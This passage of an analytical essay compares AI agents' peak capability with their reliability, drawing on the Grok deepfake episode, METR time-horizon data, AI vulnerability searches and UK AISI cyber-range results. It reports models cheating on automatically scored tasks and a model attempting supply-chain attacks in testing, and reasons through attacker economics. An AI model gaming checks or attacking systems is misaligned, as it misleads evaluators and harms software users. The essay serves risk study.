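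xAI's risk assessment before the episode had considered people who might use Grok for blackmail or sexual exploitation. It had not considered that large numbers of users might make sexual deepfakes, and it rated their periodic generation a "low" risk. That was a mistake about how many people would try, since the company already knew the capability was there.

European regulators have moved more slowly. EU law requires X to assess the risks its service creates, but Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, points out that none of X's three annual reports assessed Grok. She also cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. The European Commission had still not decided its case when an EU ban on nudification tools took effect in early December 2026. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation,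 reports that Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X on 12 January and decided in February that its powers did not cover xAI itself. By mid-October Ofcom had narrowed the case to illegal content and had not found a breach, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026).

### How much ease of use explains

This history fits poorly with the view that the first demonstration matters most. Convincing sexual fakes existed eight years before they flooded X, and use grew as they became easier to make. But the surveys counted different things at long intervals, so the growth before Grok could equally be the steady climb that the smooth view predicts.

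The jump on X was steep, but ease of use alone doesn't explain its timing, because the account had been editing images since April. Better image quality doesn't explain it either, since the last recorded improvement came in July. Ease of use seems to have made mass participation possible months before publicity triggered it. A practical threshold may therefore be visible only in hindsight, because a tool can be easy enough for millions of people to misuse before most of them think of doing so.

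Lax rules also matter. Other companies' chatbots could edit photos by 2025, but they had stricter rules and didn't publish the result under the victim's post, and none set off a comparable flood. X and xAI blamed "adversarial users" who got around the safeguards. AI Forensics disagreed and found that simple, direct requests were enough. If that is right, most users met no obstacle. A refusal deters casual users much as a hard-to-use tool does, because getting past it takes effort that many people won't make. The episode therefore doesn't show how much of the flood was due to easy software and how much to permissive rules.

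It is even weaker evidence about reliability. A single flawed image can humiliate its victim. The maker also sees at once whether the edit worked and can try again in seconds, so a user whose tool failed half the time would need only one extra request on average. In a long technical project, a failed attempt can take months, and the person may never learn which step went wrong.

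## Success-rate curves of software agents

The most detailed public measurements of how reliably AI agents complete long technical tasks come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It tests agents mainly on ordinary software work, and has measured enough models to show how far their reliable performance falls short of their best.

### How METR measures time horizons

A time horizon is the task length at which an agent succeeds at a stated rate, such as 50% or 80%. Task length is the time a human expert needs. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than human experts on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon describes how hard the work is, not how long the agent runs.

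METR first pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do each task as fast as they can, usually with the same instructions and tools as the agents. It then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. Where it has no reliable times, it mostly uses expert estimates. The contractors start without knowing the project, so a two-hour task is two hours' work for a new hire, and someone who already knew the project might need much less.

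The suite has about 230 tasks, from one second to more than 20 hours long, and a program can check the results. Each agent tries each task about six to eight times, and every attempt counts as a pass or a fail. METR then fits a success-rate curve, which shows how the agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The curve is logistic, meaning S-shaped when task length is on a logarithmic scale:

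p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is a quarter of the 50% horizon if β is 1 and a tenth if β is 0.6.

### The gap between 50% and 80%

The table gives both horizons for four models that were at or near the top of METR's chart when they came out. Toby Ord's *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025) gives the figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a series of forum posts, quotes METR's figures for o3 and GPT-5. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from a later analysis by METR.

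| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 4 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 hour 32 minutes | 20 minutes | 5 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | just over 1 hour | about 10 |

In one year the 50% horizon grew about twelvefold and the 80% horizon four- to fivefold. The last row is based on a larger set of tasks than the others, but that is unlikely to explain much of the difference. When METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on the larger set, the results generally stayed within the old margins of error.

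The shape of the curve probably explains more. On a logistic curve, a strong agent almost never fails a very short task. Real agents occasionally do, and a few such failures make the whole curve shallower, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. METR tested this by counting all of Opus 4.6's attempts at tasks under 15 minutes as successes. The 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9, even though the change only added successes, and the 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than 2 hours. The ratio of the two horizons returned to roughly 4, where it stood for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The failures on short tasks were still real, however, and anyone depending on the agent would have to catch them.

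Gaps in the data can also distort the curve. *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on almost 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, yet its 50% horizon was 59 minutes. The model had solved none of the tasks lasting two to four hours, and fitting the curve to those failures lowered the estimate.

### Tasks of a day or a week

Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks because it contains too few long ones. Opus 4.6 was already close to that limit. Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that its 50% horizon had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra also reports that, of 19 tasks longer than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 (74%) at least some of the time and only four (21%) reliably. The first figure measures its peak capability on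 day-long work, and the second measures its reliability.

Task lengths are uncertain too. METR calculates that 80% of its estimated times fall within a factor of four of the true value. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried this uncertainty through to the results and found that the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were systematically wrong. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. So METR's data are a much better guide to how fast agents are improving than to what any one agent can do.

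METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), uses much longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. In January, Cotra's central forecast was a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. Most of the human times in the new task set are estimates, so the working week is a rough figure.

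The update also tested judgement. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's staff scored the designs. The staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Claude Opus 5.5 still scored "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier had been clearly below it. METR has too few tasks of this kind to establish a trend.

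Very long tasks tend to split into parts, which raises a further problem. Fixing one bug is hard to divide among people, but a team can split a month's work into pieces and check each one. Cotra argues that if agents became dependable on two-week tasks, they might make steady progress on projects of almost any size, with some agents managing others. She thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing a large project cleanly is itself a long task. But when agents' measured horizon was about 12 hours, they had already written a working compiler from a precise specification, a job that would take a person weeks or months.

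### Estimating the 99% horizon

METR publishes no 99% time horizon, although plenty of work requires success rates that high. Measuring one would take many more tasks, and they would have to be very short, which makes them hard to design and time. The result would also depend heavily on the method and on any faulty tasks, since even a perfect agent scores only 99% if one task in a hundred is broken.

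In May 2025, the philosopher Ord suggested a simple model of how success rates fall as tasks get longer. It assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time. The agent's 50% horizon is then a half-life, because its success rate halves each time the task grows by that length. This is the p^n formula for chains of steps, with minutes in place of steps. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent that succeeds on 70% of one-hour tasks succeeds on 49% of two-hour tasks. The model puts the 80% horizon at about a third of the 50% horizon and the 99% horizon at about a seventieth. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's measured 80% horizon was a quarter of its 50% horizon, which Ord considered close enough given the noise.

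Gus Hamilton then fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data, and Ord changed his mind. With T again as the 50% horizon, the chance of success on a task of length t is

S(t) = 2^(−(t/T)^k).

If k is 1, this is the constant-failure model. If k is below 1, the risk of failure per minute falls as the task goes on. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026) reports that Hamilton found k below 1 for every model, usually around 0.6, with little change over the years. For the human contractors, k was about 0.37.

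Solving for the task length at a success rate p gives T × (log₂(1/p))^(1/k). For an agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours, and for people with the same 50% horizon, the results are:

| Success rate | Constant failure (k = 1) | Agents (k = 0.6) | People (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 33 hours | 74 hours | 257 hours |
| 50% | 10 hours | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| 80% | 3.2 hours | 1.5 hours | 28 minutes |
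| 99% | 9 minutes | 31 seconds | 0.4 seconds |

Under Hamilton's correction, agents are better at very long tasks than Ord first thought, and worse at short ones. An agent that succeeds half the time on ten-hour tasks may be 99% reliable only on tasks that take a person half a minute. The figure of 0.4 seconds for people is absurd, which is a good reason not to take any curve literally so far from the tasks it was fitted to.

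Ord noted in 2025 that differences between tasks can make the failure rate fall over time, even if agents don't settle into a task and make fewer mistakes. Suppose that for every hour of human work, an agent has a 50% chance of failing on half the tasks and a 5% chance on the other half. In the first hour it fails on 27.5% of all tasks. By the fifth hour most attempts at the hard tasks have already failed, so only about 8% of the remaining attempts fail, even though the risk on each task hasn't changed. The low human k could likewise come from pooling contractors of different ability.

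The 99% horizon also depends on the family of curves chosen. Hamilton's curve and METR's logistic curve fit the data about equally well, but Hamilton's gives a 99% horizon one twentieth as long. The fits are similar because most of the information comes from tasks on which agents sometimes succeed and sometimes fail, where the two curves nearly coincide. They diverge on short tasks. Cutting a short task to a tenth of its length makes failure about ten times rarer on METR's curve with β at 1, but only four times rarer on Hamilton's with k at 0.6. This difference has built up by the time the failure rate is down to 1%. For the agent in the table, METR's curve with β at 1 would give a 99% horizon of 6 minutes, while Hamilton's gives 31 seconds.

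METR tried about a dozen methods on Opus 4.6, and the reasonable ones gave time horizons that differed by a factor of about 1.5 at 50% success and 2 at 80%. In METR's tests, several methods, including both of these curves, predicted results on held-out tasks about equally well. More attempts at the same tasks wouldn't quickly show which curve is right. An agent with a true success rate of 99% would complete a hundred separate tasks without a failure 37% of the time, and an agent that fails twice as often would do so 13% of the time. Ord slightly prefers Hamilton's curve because it seems more plausible in advance, but he calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". Claims that agents have passed a practical threshold at 99% on hour-long work, or that they are years away from it, are therefore extrapolations.

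### Repeated attempts at one task

Tasks of similar length can differ greatly in difficulty. METR reports that on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded in all six runs on about a third, failed in all six on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each run had an independent 50% chance of success, GPT-5 would have succeeded in all six on only about one task in 64.

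As in the office and mathematics tests, the average success rate doesn't show this split. Suppose GPT-5 succeeds half the time on each of the mixed tasks, for an overall average of 50%. The simple formula then gives a 97% chance of at least one success in five attempts. With a third of the tasks always solved, a third never solved and a third mixed, the chance is 66%, and more attempts cannot raise it above 67%. The agent gets all five attempts right on 34% of tasks, compared with 3% under the simple formula.

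METR makes only a handful of attempts at each task, so an agent that never succeeded may still be capable of it. An agent with a 10% chance of success on each attempt would fail six times in a row 53% of the time. Someone who could make hundreds of attempts and recognise the one that worked might therefore complete some of the tasks that appear hopeless.

The split matters for misuse because people differ in how much choice they have. Someone who needs one particular job done may find that it is among the third that always fail, in which case retrying will not help. The mass attackers in the work-averse model have more choice because they would accept any of a hundred targets. They can drop the jobs that fail and repeat the ones that always work, so they can depend on an agent whose average success rate is only 50%.

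### Whether reliability lags behind accuracy

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, a February 2026 study by Rabanser and colleagues, argues that a single success rate leaves out too much. It divides reliability into four dimensions: consistency across repeated attempts; robustness to changes such as a reworded request or a faulty tool; predictability, or whether an agent's confidence matches how often it is right; and safety, or how much damage its failures do. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two benchmarks, one of general assistant tasks and one of simulated customer service. Newer models were considerably more accurate than older ones but only slightly more reliable.

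In METR's data, however, the 50% and 80% horizons seem to grow at about the same rate. Across the models METR had tested by early 2025, the 50% horizon doubled every 212 days and the 80% horizon every 213 days. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend. Hamilton's fits are consistent with this, since k stayed much the same while T grew. The wider gap for Opus 4.6 is only weak evidence against parallel trends, because a few failures on easy tasks strongly affect the size of that gap.

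The two findings can both be true because they measure different things. Suppose an older model always solves 10 of 30 tasks, never solves another 10, and succeeds half the time on the remaining 10. A newer model always solves 15, never solves 5, and succeeds half the time on the other 10. Accuracy rises from 50% to 67%, but both models are inconsistent on a third of the tasks. A consistency score would therefore stay the same, although users could depend on the newer model for five more tasks. METR's horizons capture this kind of progress. They don't measure robustness, because every attempt starts from the same instructions. They also don't measure how much damage a failure does.

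If the trends do run in parallel, there is a fairly regular delay between when an agent first manages a kind of task half the time and when it becomes dependable. With the 80% horizon at a quarter of the 50% horizon, going from 50% to 80% takes two doublings, which was 14 months at the pace of early 2025 and is about seven at the latest pace of 3.6 months per doubling. At the latest pace, going from 50% to 99% would take almost two years on the constant-failure model and about three with k at 0.6. The threshold claim needs a delay like this between first demonstration and wide use. Its length depends on the success rate people actually require, which METR's data don't show.

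Nothing in these trends looks like a sudden jump, but one recent analysis suggests how steady progress could produce one. William Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) re-examined METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, extra length hardly made tasks more difficult for AI. A slight improvement in that range can therefore let an agent complete a wide range of new tasks at once. The step from 30 minutes to 5 hours is much harder, although it is also a tenfold increase.

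### Cheating, and work outside the test

A program scores most of METR's tasks, and a model can sometimes get a passing score without doing the work. METR searches for such cheating automatically and by hand, and several people review the suspicious runs before it finalises the scores. How METR counts cheating can change the result a great deal. Suppose a model honestly solves half of its attempts at ten-hour tasks and cheats on another 20%. Its success rate is 50% if METR counts cheating as failure, 62.5% if it discards those runs, and 70% if it counts them as successes. On a logistic curve with β at 1, the 50% horizon would be 10, 17 or 23 hours, respectively. None of these is obviously right, because a model that cheats might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had tried.

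A result obtained by cheating is usually worthless to the user, even if it scores well. Cheating also weakens the case for retries, because the automatic check that should pick out good attempts accepts bad ones too.

A model may also score higher because it saw some of the tasks in training. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and without them the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 falls by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks. The drop comes mostly from a few tasks that involve making a program run better, and Opus 4.6 seems to excel at such tasks in general. METR therefore attributes the drop to the small number of tasks, not to cheating.

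Agents do worse on everyday work. In November 2026, the research group Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own staff's work. None met the standard Epoch sets for an employee (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's index of benchmark scores.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Ramez Naam, an author and investor, compared benchmark forecasts with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about agents' success on their employees' own tasks. By his estimate, the 80% horizon was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, while estimates based on METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long. Naam produced the longer estimates by converting scores on Epoch's index into horizons, so they are not METR measurements. Employees also sometimes ask for impossible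 things. If one request in five were impossible, even a perfect agent could not succeed more than 80% of the time, and its 80% horizon would be close to zero. A gap this wide still suggests that METR's tasks, with their clear instructions and automatic marking, make agents look much more dependable than they are on messier work.

Horizons depend at least as much on the kind of work. Horizons for mathematics are similar to those for software, but horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen are 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models perceive images poorly (METR, 2026). Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in a real kitchen was about two minutes. A long horizon on software is therefore weak evidence of how much an agent could help with physical or laboratory work.

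## Finding software flaws, where one success in many attempts can be enough

Finding security flaws is the hardest case for the claim that reliability is what makes AI useful for serious misuse. METR's time horizons count every failed attempt against an agent, which makes sense for work that someone needs done today. But a person looking for flaws can run the same search a hundred times on their own copy of a program, throw away ninety-nine useless results and keep the one real flaw. If runs are cheap and a real flaw is easy to recognise, a 1% success rate may be enough.

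In an early example, the security researcher Sean Heelan tested OpenAI's o3 on a flaw he had already found by hand in the Linux operating system (*How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, May 2025). He gave the model about 3,300 lines of relevant code and ran the same request 100 times. It found the flaw in 8 runs, reported no flaw in 66 and raised 28 false alarms. These figures add up to 102, and Heelan doesn't explain why. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found the flaw in 3 of 100 runs, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet never found it.

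When Heelan gave o3 about 12,000 lines of code, it found the known flaw in only one of 100 runs. But in the output of the other runs, he noticed a report of a second flaw in the program, which is one of the world's most widely used. This flaw was new to him and turned out to be real.

The result depended heavily on Heelan's own skill. He chose the code, told the model what kind of flaw to look for and knew the program well enough to recognise a real one. He estimated that there was about one useful report for every 50 useless ones. In reply to a reader, he wrote that 99% nonsense doesn't matter if you have some way to verify the results. That much nonsense is a serious problem without a way to check it. Some of o3's reports described a weakness in his own fix for the first flaw, but he doubted he would have read so many carefully enough to notice.

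### The price of one success

A low success rate matters less when each run is cheap. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead*, a December 2025 essay from a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, proposes measuring the "expected cost per success", which is the total cost of all runs divided by the number of successes. On one of Irregular's challenges, a model succeeded in 1.7% of runs at $3.81 each, or $224 per success. On a longer challenge, it succeeded in 4.16% of runs at $40.18 each, or $965 per success. The longer challenge therefore cost about four times as much to solve, despite its higher success rate. Irregular argues that evaluators should treat both as solved in practice.

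The average cost of a success can mislead a buyer with a fixed budget. If runs are independent, somebody who spends $224 on the first challenge still has a 36% chance of getting nothing. A 95% chance of success takes about 175 runs and costs $670, which many criminals could also afford.

The measure leaves out the cost of checking which results are real. If a run produces m reports on average and checking each one costs v, a real finding costs (c + mv)/p. In Heelan's first test, m was 0.36 and p was 0.08. Suppose a run costs $1 and an expert needs an hour, at $100, to check a report. Each real finding then costs about $460, including only $12.50 for running the model. With fifty false reports for every real one, checking alone costs about $5,000 per real finding. An automatic check removes nearly all of that expense, so it can matter more than a large improvement in the success rate.

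### Mythos Preview's searches

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published in April 2026, reports searches on a much larger scale. Carlini and colleagues ran the model, which Anthropic had withheld from general release, about 1,000 times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for less than $20,000 in total. The most serious flaw it found had gone unnoticed for 27 years, and the search produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the old flaw cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that this figure "only makes sense with full hindsight", since nobody knew beforehand which run would succeed. A fairer estimate is $20,000 for the most serious flaw, or a few hundred dollars for an average finding.

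Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a widely used video program, cost about $10,000 and found several important flaws. In another test, the team ran the model once on each of about 7,000 starting points in open-source software and graded the worst crash it could cause. The model reached the most serious of five grades on ten fully patched programs, or in about one of every 700 attempts. An attacker might have taken over those ten programs.

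The searchers covered many programs and many parts of each program rather than repeatedly attempting one task, so the retry formula doesn't strictly apply. Like the mass attackers in the work-averse model, they accepted whatever they found.

The searches also had an unusually good check. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on errors in how programs use memory, which a standard testing tool detects automatically. They had earlier sent Firefox's developers 112 such findings from Claude Opus 4.6, and every one was real. A check this good almost removes Iyengar's ceiling on the value of retries. No comparable tool detects flaws in a program's logic, such as a login page that admits the wrong person, and the team could not confirm those findings nearly as well.

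Mythos Preview also seems to have been easy to use. Anthropic engineers without formal security training asked it to produce a working exploit overnight and had one the next morning. But they were professional programmers with unrestricted access to the model, so their success is weak evidence of what a novice with an ordinary account could have done.

### GPT-6 Astra on real systems

Irregular ran a broader test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, using three suites. The FrontierCyber suite, described in Irregular's *FrontierCyber*, uses real phones, databases and other software with no planted flaws. The model has to reach a fixed goal, such as obtaining a hidden value, and the system itself confirms whether it succeeded. CyScenarioBench tests long attacks with many stages, and the Atomic suite has narrower tasks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the model with OpenAI's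 earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench, average success | 27% | 59% |
| Atomic, finding and exploiting flaws, average success | 85% | 100% |
| Atomic, simulated network attacks, average success | 94% | 100% |
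| Atomic, evasion, average success | 51% | 52% |

Across the FrontierCyber suite, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, or 38%, against 34 for Sol. It did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, probably because Irregular has to predict each challenge's difficulty before any model has tried it. Astra solved none of the elite challenges, but this is weak evidence of a limit. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that there were seven, and a model that could solve a third of such challenges would fail all seven about 6% of the time.

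Astra solved 20 of the 22 tasks in the Atomic suite at least once. That is far higher than 38%, but the tasks are also much easier, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of counting a single success. CyScenarioBench isolates it by giving both measures for the same ten scenarios. Astra's average success rate was 59%, but it solved nine of the ten at least once. The second result matters more to an attacker who can start again, while an attacker with a single try has roughly a 59% chance on a typical scenario, and less if the real target has defenders watching.

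### Who checks the reports

The work of checking reported flaws often falls on people who did not ask for the search. Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a free program for transferring data that runs on more than twenty billion devices and other installations. AI-written reports began to overwhelm the project before the models were good at finding flaws. Some described functions that did not exist and crashes that never happened. Stenberg (2026) writes in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* that each report takes hours to days to assess, and that curl stopped paying rewards for reported flaws on 1 February 2026.

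Better models did not end the problem. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *ignore the slop* that by October, invented reports had been "practically gone" since the spring. All of the hundreds of recent reports involved AI, and many came with a working demonstration of the flaw, which had once been hard to produce. More accurate reports take longer to handle because nobody can dismiss them at a glance. Stenberg's weekly update for 24 October 2026 mentions about ten new reports a day. That month the project decided to handle all but the most serious flaws in public so that outsiders could help. *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (Stenberg, 2026) describes the project's main maintainers as strained and overloaded.

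Other projects still get plenty of poor reports. In a Linux Foundation survey, large projects suffered most from low-quality AI submissions, and their maintainers ranked burnout as their top concern (Zorz, 2026, *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*).

Two scans of curl show how much the success rate depends on what counts as a success. In May, a scan by Mythos Preview listed five supposedly confirmed flaws. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that hours of expert review reduced them to one, of low severity. In November, Anthropic's scanning service sent 45 more reports. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) classes five as low-severity security flaws, 36 as ordinary bugs, three as not bugs and one as completely wrong. That means 91% of the reports identified a real problem, but only 11% identified a security flaw. The gap is partly due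 to the project's recent adoption of a stricter definition of a security flaw. curl is also among the most heavily checked programs in the world, and Stenberg expects projects that have never used AI scanners to find far more. He thought the excitement about Mythos Preview was mainly marketing, but he considers AI tools much better than older tools at finding flaws.

Anthropic's wider figures show the same bottleneck. By May, Mythos Preview had reported 23,019 possible flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that 1,752 of these serious flaws were checked, mostly by outside security firms, and that about 91% were real and 62% were confirmed as high or critical. Anthropic had passed roughly 530 serious flaws on to maintainers, and 75 of those had been patched. Some maintainers had asked the company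 to slow down.

Outsiders have questioned these numbers. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier objects that Anthropic withholds the details, and he rejects the idea that Mythos Preview finds flaws better than other models do. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, reviewed the company's public ledger in September, when it listed 2,736 findings, of which developers had fixed 202 and Anthropic had withdrawn 245. Among the flaws that both Claude and maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that severe. Garrity takes the withdrawals as a reason to doubt Anthropic's claim that 91.4% of checked findings are real. But even if every withdrawal was a false alarm, they make up only 9% of the ledger, close to the 8.6% error rate that the claim implies. More withdrawals may follow, since over 2,000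 findings were still awaiting a fix.

An attacker can skip most of this work by stopping at the first flaw that works, whereas a maintainer must assess every report because ignoring a real flaw would leave users exposed. The same half-checked findings are therefore more useful to an attacker who can tell which ones are real.

curl's history suggests that this proviso mattered for some time. Heelan could use o3 in May 2025 at a success rate of 1% because he could judge its output. The people who sent invented reports to curl had easy tools too, but either could not tell good results from bad or didn't try. Real findings arrived in large numbers only around spring 2026, once the models had become more dependable. That is one project's experience, but it fits the view that experts profit from peak capability well before everyone else does.

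### From a flaw to an attack

Finding a flaw may not be enough to carry out an attack. The victim's program may never use the flawed code, outsiders may be unable to reach it, or the attacker may have to get past other defences. After several thousand scans of Linux, Mythos Preview had found flaws that an outsider could trigger remotely, but it could not turn any of them into a working attack. It did manage nearly a dozen attacks that combine several flaws, but these require the attacker to already have an account on the machine.

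But models have quickly become better at exploiting flaws. Claude Opus 4.6 turned flaws it had found in Firefox into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times. Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026 and the comparison in April, so its two successes, which looked like flukes, were a warning of this improvement about two months ahead.

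Astra's results are harder to interpret. It exploited a flaw in a common browser, but with one of the browser's main protections switched off. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, meaning one with all its defences in place. However, Socket reports that in OpenAI's own tests, Astra produced a working exploit against a hardened operating system within 12 hours. That result matters because OpenAI's safety rules define the "Critical" level of cyber capability partly by exploits against hardened systems. Astra was hardly better than Sol at evasion, which a long intrusion would probably require.

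Attackers can also exploit flaws that are already public but that some owners haven't patched. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, note that much real harm comes from these flaws. Finding flaws had plainly become cheap by the time of Mosk's study, yet the number that attackers exploited did not clearly rise. That counts against the first-demonstration view, though some attacks may still come.

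### When peak capability is the better guide

Peak capability is most informative when a failed attempt does the attacker little harm and leaves the next one just as likely to succeed. A search on a private copy of a program meets this condition because nobody notices the failures, but an intrusion into a live network often doesn't. Suppose each attempt has a 2% chance of success and a 5% chance of alerting the defenders, who then shut the attacker out for good. The chance of succeeding before being shut out is 2/(2 + 5), or 29%, however much money the attacker has. With a 50% success rate per attempt, that chance would be 91%. Irregular makes the same distinction between criminals who try many systems and a state that needs to enter one particular system unseen.

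The searcher must also be able to recognise a success with little effort, and the model must be able to solve the task at all. Finally, it helps if one success has lasting value. An exploit for a single flaw in a popular program can work against every unpatched copy, as EternalBlue did. A fraudster whose agent must deceive each victim separately depends much more on the agent's average success rate.

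Where these conditions hold, the amount evaluators spent before giving up matters more than the success rate. Irregular recommends reporting that amount, because a challenge that a model hasn't solved after $10,000 of attempts is very different from one that evaluators abandoned after $2.

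## The UK government's simulated network attacks

Failed attempts hurt an intruder in a company's network more than they hurt someone searching for flaws in private, so an agent's success rate per attempt should matter more for intrusions. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, publishes some of the most detailed measurements of that rate. It runs agents on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for testing attack and defence. In April 2026 it reported the first time a model had finished one of its ranges. By November, two newer models had solved a harder range in every completed run.

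### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

"The Last Ones" simulates an attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines. It has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. "Cooling Tower" simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. In both simulations, the agent starts with access to the network, and AISI has planted weaknesses for it to find.

For a year and a half, models got further into The Last Ones without finishing it. With a budget of 10 million tokens (the chunks of text that models read and write), GPT-4o, from August 2024, completed 1.7 steps on average, and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8. The best single run by any model up to then, at any budget, completed 22 steps.

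Then AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview had completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts, each with up to 100 million tokens. It averaged 22 steps, equal to the previous record for a single run. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 with the same budget.

These figures imply that the seven unfinished attempts stopped after about 18 steps on average. If every step were equally hard, the p^n formula would give a 96.3% chance of success per step, and failed attempts would typically stop after about 12. The agent failed later than the formula predicts, probably because some of the later steps are harder than the rest.

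AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports later tests of a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. No model had finished Cooling Tower before. The earlier version had got stuck in Cooling Tower's ordinary office systems, so its failure revealed little about how well it could attack industrial equipment. Under the p^n formula, going from 30% to 60% on The Last Ones requires the success rate per step to rise from 96.3% to 98.4%. Both versions had the same name, so anyone who followed only new model releases would have missed the improvement.

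The Decoder reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts. AISI later gave the figure as 3 of 10 without explaining the change. It may have rerun the test, as it did with Mythos Preview, or rescored one of the attempts. The difference is too small to affect any conclusion.

### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months designing, building and securing its hardest range, Zero Energy, and expected it to last much longer than it did. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design. The range simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and AISI did not plant a way in, so an agent has to find one itself.

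AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that two OpenAI models solved Zero Energy in every completed run and a third model never did. The times and costs below come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes in completed runs | none | 11 of 11 | 12 of 12 |
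| Median time per success | – | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost per success | – | $429 | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. As with the $50 run that found the old OpenBSD flaw, no one could have known in advance which run would cost so little, so the median cost is a better guide. But these runs all succeeded, so unlike in the OpenBSD search, a buyer would not also have had to pay for hundreds of failures.

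Some news reports contrasted the five-hour run with the five months spent building the test. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares building a test with passing it. AISI considers Zero Energy significantly harder than The Last Ones, which would take a human 20 hours, but cannot say by how much. It has not said how long Zero Energy would take a human.

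Both Astra models have a perfect score, but GPT-6.2 Astra's median time and median cost are each more than 60% lower than the other model's. Once an agent succeeds nearly every time, further progress shows up mainly in speed and price, and both affect who can use it.

### How much ten or twelve runs can show

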